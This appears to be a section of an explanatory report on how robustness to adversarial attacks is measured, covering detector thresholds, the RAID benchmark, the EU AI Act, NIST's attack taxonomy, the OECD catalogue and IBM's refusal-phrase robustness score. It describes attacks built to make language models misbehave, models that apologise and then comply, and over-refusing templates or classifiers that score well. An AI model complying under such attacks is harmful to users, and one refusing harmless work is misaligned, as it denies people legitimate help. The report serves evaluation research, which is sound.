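Every row uses the same detector and attack. Between the last two rows, the absolute drop shrinks while the relative drop grows, because the detector catches few texts at the strictest threshold even before the attack.

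If each detector uses its own default threshold, one that raises many false alarms can look robust, just as a classifier that always gives the same answer can. Dugan and colleagues (2024) avoid this in RAID, a large benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, by comparing them at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%.

The right false positive rate depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A school that checks 10,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag 500 at a rate of 5% and 10 at a rate of 0.1%. The threshold should also stay the same before and after the attack, since a school can't adjust it for an attack it doesn't know about. The same considerations apply to classifiers that screen prompts to an AI system. The share of attacks they block is hard to interpret without the share of harmless prompts they refuse.

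### Law, standards and product scores

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Siedel and colleagues note that resistance to adversarial inputs falls under both robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score. The Act encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but Siedel and colleagues found in 2024 that standardised and widely applicable methods were still missing.

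An amendment to the Act has given developers more time to prepare by postponing the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in 2025. It sorts attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which helps testers describe a threat model. It doesn't define a robustness score or a pass mark.

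The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry that defines attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The entry doesn't specify the attack, the budget, which inputs count, or whether ten attempts on one input count once or ten times.

The entry also lists gradient masking among the techniques that can strengthen a model. That is poor advice, because defences with masked gradients did badly in retests. The OECD notes that it neither vets nor endorses the metrics in the catalogue.

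Companies also sell robustness scores as part of their products. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric* (2025) scores a prompt template, a reusable set of instructions for a language model, from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The software sends the model prompts designed to make it misbehave and compares the replies with a list of phrases that models use to refuse.

The score can be too low or too high, so it is not a true bound on robustness in either direction. IBM describes it as a lower bound because a model may deflect an attack without using any phrase on the list, for example by asking a clarifying question. But the score can also be too high, either because a model apologises with a phrase on the list and then complies, or because a stronger attack would succeed where the ones in the test failed.

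The score also lacks a clean baseline, so a template that makes the model refuse every request would get a perfect 1. IBM doesn't state how the score weights basic, intermediate and advanced attacks. It warns that random sampling makes the score vary slightly between runs, and gives a minimum of 50 model responses for each variable in the template. With 50 independent responses, a score of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.08, so a difference of 0.05 between two templates could easily be due to chance.
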